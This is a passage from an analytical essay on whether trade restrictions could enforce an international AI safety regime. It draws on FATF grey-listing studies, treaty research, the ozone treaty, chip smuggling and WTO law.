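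*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The study covered 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. It used lasso, a statistical method that selects the most useful control variables from a long list, to separate the effect of listing from influences such as interest rates and global growth. Long-term business investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans all fell. The drop was sharp, but inflows recovered quickly, perhaps because investors had overreacted to the news. Some earlier studies had found little or no effect.

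A later paper, Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), estimates a much smaller fall in banking and capital inflows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They tried to isolate the effect of the listing itself, since banks often react while an evaluation is still under way. In a country with a quarterly GDP of $50 billion, the IMF economists' figure would mean a loss of $3.8 billion, and Lagarda and Verastegui's a loss of between $650 million and $1.3 billion.

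Lagarda and Verastegui also found that leaving the list restored only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. This makes countries more afraid of being listed, but it also weakens their incentive to reform once they are. A country that loses 10 and can recover only 4 has no financial reason to spend 5 on reform. An AI regime should therefore warn countries before withdrawing market access and restore it promptly after they reform.

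Both studies measure *L*, not safety. Neither shows that grey-listing reduces crime, and Lagarda and Verastegui say their results don't address that question.

The cost also falls unevenly. Lagarda and Verastegui found the largest effects in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade. The grey list of February 2021 included Albania, Ghana, Jamaica and Pakistan, but no member of the G20. The G20 members Turkey and South Africa later spent time on it, but the United States has never been listed. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies. Congress passed a disclosure law in January 2021, and the FATF raised the rating in 2024. A year later, the US Treasury exempted American companies from the law. Banks couldn't respond by avoiding the United States, because they enforce the lists to keep their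 access to dollars.

### What the study of treaties supports

Trager and colleagues also cite a much broader study as evidence that trade penalties work. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. It combined the 82 studies that reported enough detail, which covered 53 treaties. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect overall.

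Trager and colleagues take this to mean that agreements with a trade component are much more likely to work. But the finding is about treaties whose subject is trade or finance, whereas the IAIO would deal with safety and use trade restrictions as a penalty. When two countries cut tariffs, each gains exports and can raise its tariffs again if the other cheats. A country that restrains its AI companies bears the cost itself but shares the benefit with the whole world. Mathieu Poirier, one of the study's authors, said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement mechanisms, so penalties can't explain why those treaties succeeded.

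Another result from the same research supports the IAIO's case more strongly. Enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to improve the results of treaties on other subjects. Poirier and Hoffman give financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of enforcement in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. On this evidence, the IAIO would achieve little if it only audited governments and published its findings. The researchers also found that treaties worked better when fewer countries negotiated them, which favours starting with a small group.

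This evidence is suggestive at best. Governments accept penalties more readily when they already intend to comply, so their intentions, not the penalties, may explain the compliance. The study also converted every result to a scale that depends on statistical strength, so it doesn't show how much safer a penalty would make anyone. It found no measurable effect for maritime treaties, although the IMO is one of the IAIO's models. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers may have studied some of these treaties too little. The findings don't cover the FATF, because governments created it without a treaty.

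The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a closer precedent than any trade agreement. Its members stopped trading ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it, and barred products containing them, such as refrigerators. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the protocol to HFCs, cooling gases that warm the climate. Rabe (2026) notes that governments kept loss of market access as a penalty for non-compliance when they made this extension.

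The amendment also put some pressure on the United States. American manufacturers didn't want to lose foreign customers, so they urged the Senate to approve it. The Senate did so in 2022, although the ban on trade with outsiders doesn't start until 2033. Trade pressure can therefore influence even a very large country if its own industry wants to join. But *C* was low for the ozone rules because chemical companies had substitutes to sell and an international fund paid many of the poorer countries' costs. An AI developer may have no substitute for a model that fails a safety test.

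### How one exit can lead to others

Trager and colleagues concede that exits could cascade. The inequality shows how this could happen even if every state began as a willing member. In the invented group below, *p* is 0.5 and *L* is 10 times the share of the group's original market still inside it. A state with compliance cost *C* stays only while that share is above *C*/5. At the start the share is 100%, so every state has a reason to comply. Then Country 1 leaves after an election.

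| | Share of the original market | *C* | Stays while the remaining share is above | Share left after it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 25% | Leaves for political reasons | – | 75% |
| Country 2 | 20% | 4 | 80% | 55% |
| Country 3 | 20% | 3 | 60% | 35% |
| Country 4 | 20% | 2 | 40% | 15% |
| Country 5 | 15% | 1 | 20% | None |

If Country 1 had held only 15% of the market, the group would have kept 85% and no other country would have left. The group could also have stopped the cascade by helping Country 2. If the IAIO's offer to monitor companies on a state's behalf had cut Country 2's cost from 4 to 3, Country 2 would have stayed when the group's share fell to 75%, and so would all the others. Helping the member with the highest compliance costs may therefore do more to hold a group together than a harsher penalty.

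Real governments wouldn't leave as mechanically as this, because they also value safety, have contracts to honour, and can negotiate with a member that threatens to leave. But the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that when several institutions govern the same field, dissatisfied countries can choose the forum that suits them or create a rival one. WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation founded in 2026, does not certify countries. If it began to, and its members opened their markets to each other on easier terms, states that had lost an IAIO certificate would lose much less trade.

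### Which imports contain uncertified AI?

An import ban works only if someone can recognise the product. Trager and colleagues describe how forestry handles this with chain-of-custody auditing. Certified wood looks the same as uncertified wood, so auditors follow it through every company that handles it. For software, which has the same problem, they mention techniques for marking who owns a digital file and showing that nobody has altered it.

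Such techniques can confirm that a model is an exact copy. A buyer can calculate a short digital fingerprint from the model's file and compare it with the certified version's. But changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, so buyers can't use it to tell whether a company adapted an uncertified model. Distillation is even harder to detect, since the new model may contain none of the old one's parameters.

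Suppose Talvia has regained its certificate, and its medical developer builds a new scan reader by adapting an open-weight model from the uncertified country next door. A hospital abroad could require the developer to state in writing where the underlying model came from. If the developer lied, probably only an investigator with access to its training records would find out. Honest mistakes also become more likely as supply chains get longer. If a carmaker buys software from 40 suppliers, and each has a 95% chance of correctly describing the AI it used, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.95^40, or about 13%.

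A government can make importers prove where goods come from. Since 2022, US customs officers have presumed that any goods from China's Xinjiang region were made with forced labour unless the importer shows otherwise. This is already burdensome for cotton and solar panels from one region. A similar rule for goods made with AI would be unmanageable unless it were narrowly defined, because AI may have contributed to almost any product.

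The ozone treaty's members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent. In 1993 they decided that this wasn't feasible. An AI regime could draw a similar line by covering models, online services and products that contain a model, but not goods that were only designed with AI's help, such as a chair whose designer asked a chatbot for ideas. This would be narrower than the wording of the 2023 proposal, but officials might be able to enforce it.

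### Online access, open models and smuggled chips

A government can restrict a foreign online AI service, which doesn't pass through customs, by ordering app stores to remove it, payment companies to refuse its charges and internet providers to block it. Individuals can get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. Hospitals, banks and large companies mostly won't, because they are audited and have licences to protect. A ban could therefore take away most of a foreign developer's revenue from business customers in that country, even if thousands of people evaded it.

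Trade restrictions are much better at putting pressure on a government than at containing a particular model. Leaks in a ban hardly weaken it as an incentive, because the developer and its government still lose revenue. But leaks matter a great deal if the ban is meant to keep a dangerous model away from criminals, who need only one working connection.

The FATF's lists work because banks fear being punished for what passes through their accounts. Cloud providers, app stores and payment companies are the nearest equivalents for AI. If members want these companies to turn away uncertified services, they will have to penalize companies that carelessly let them through, too.

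**Open-weight models.** A developer that gives its model away earns nothing from the downloads, so an import ban would cost it little revenue. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, has published the weights of its main models. Members could forbid their own companies to use an uncertified open model, which would reduce the model's influence and any income its developer makes from related services. Withholding chips would have more effect, since a developer needs them whether or not it charges for its model.

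**Smuggled chips.** Smugglers also get around export controls on chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. That would buy about 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. If they performed as well as the chips in the earlier calculations, they could train a model of C5's size in about six months.

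Smuggling on that scale wouldn't replace the supply of a whole national industry, which might need hundreds of thousands of chips. A state cut off from legal sales would still suffer, and *L* would stay high. But 5,000 chips could be enough for one secret project. The IAIO couldn't rely on its members' export bans to prevent such a project, and would need chip registers and inspections to detect smuggling.

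### Would WTO law allow the restrictions?

World Trade Organization rules generally forbid members to ban imports from one another or to treat one member's goods worse than another's. Refusing AI products from uncertified states would probably do both, so the importing countries would need an exception. Trager and colleagues argue in an appendix that several exceptions would be available. They assume that trade law covers AI, but acknowledge that this is debatable because members have made no specific commitments on AI.

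The WTO agreements on goods and services both allow measures that are necessary to protect life or health, as long as they aren't arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO panels weigh how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim and how severely it restricts trade. They also ask whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think a regime based on agreed international standards would probably pass if it reduced the risks. An exporter would answer that the importing country could restrict trade less by testing each model instead of excluding all models from the exporter's country.

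A dispute over shrimp shows how strong that answer could be. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. The shrimp looked and tasted the same whatever net had caught them, so the question was whether a country may restrict a product because of how someone made it. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that such a law could fall under an exception, in this case the one for conserving natural resources.

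But the Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States had applied the law. American officials had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others, and had turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets only because the boats came from uncertified countries. The United States then offered to negotiate more widely and began to admit those shipments, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001.

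The same objection would apply to the IAIO, which would also certify countries. Talvia's medical developer had followed every rule but still lost its customers when the country's certificate lapsed. To be reasonably safe under WTO law, IAIO members would need to let such a company prove that its models met the standard. Foreign officials would then have to examine individual companies, which Trager and colleagues designed the IAIO to avoid.

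They also rely on the exception for national security, which lets a country take "any action which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. But in 2019 a WTO panel ruling on Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine held that panels can check whether the exception's conditions are met. Unless the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, it must be taken during a war or another emergency in international relations. The panel found that Russia had met this condition, but in 2022 another panel found that the United States had not when it put tariffs on steel and aluminium. A permanent rule against AI from uncertified countries would be hard to present as a response to an emergency, though controls on chips with military uses might qualify more easily. The exception also covers measures that carry out a country's peace and security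 obligations under the UN Charter, so a Security Council decision would help.

A separate WTO agreement on technical barriers lets countries set safety requirements for products and encourages them to use international standards. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could supply those standards, but it would have to be open enough for its standards to count as international. In a 2012 ruling on labels for dolphin-safe tuna, the Appellate Body refused to treat a standard as international because countries could join the group behind it only by invitation. Standards from a closed club of willing states could be rejected for the same reason. The agreement also covers only goods, so it wouldn't protect a ban on an online service.

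A country that lost such a case might never face a final ruling. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for years, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear new appeals. A government that dislikes a panel's decision can still appeal and leave the case unresolved, as the United States did over the steel tariffs. The EU, China, Japan and several dozen other members have agreed to use arbitration instead, but the United States has not joined them.

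Even a final ruling has limited force against a large country. Antigua and Barbuda won a case in 2005 over American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. The United States kept its restrictions. WTO law is therefore unlikely to stop large countries from making market access conditional, but it would also give a small country little protection if they used those conditions to shut out a competitor. The IAIO would need its own appeal procedure, quick enough to rule before a company like Talvia's medical developer had lost its customers for good.
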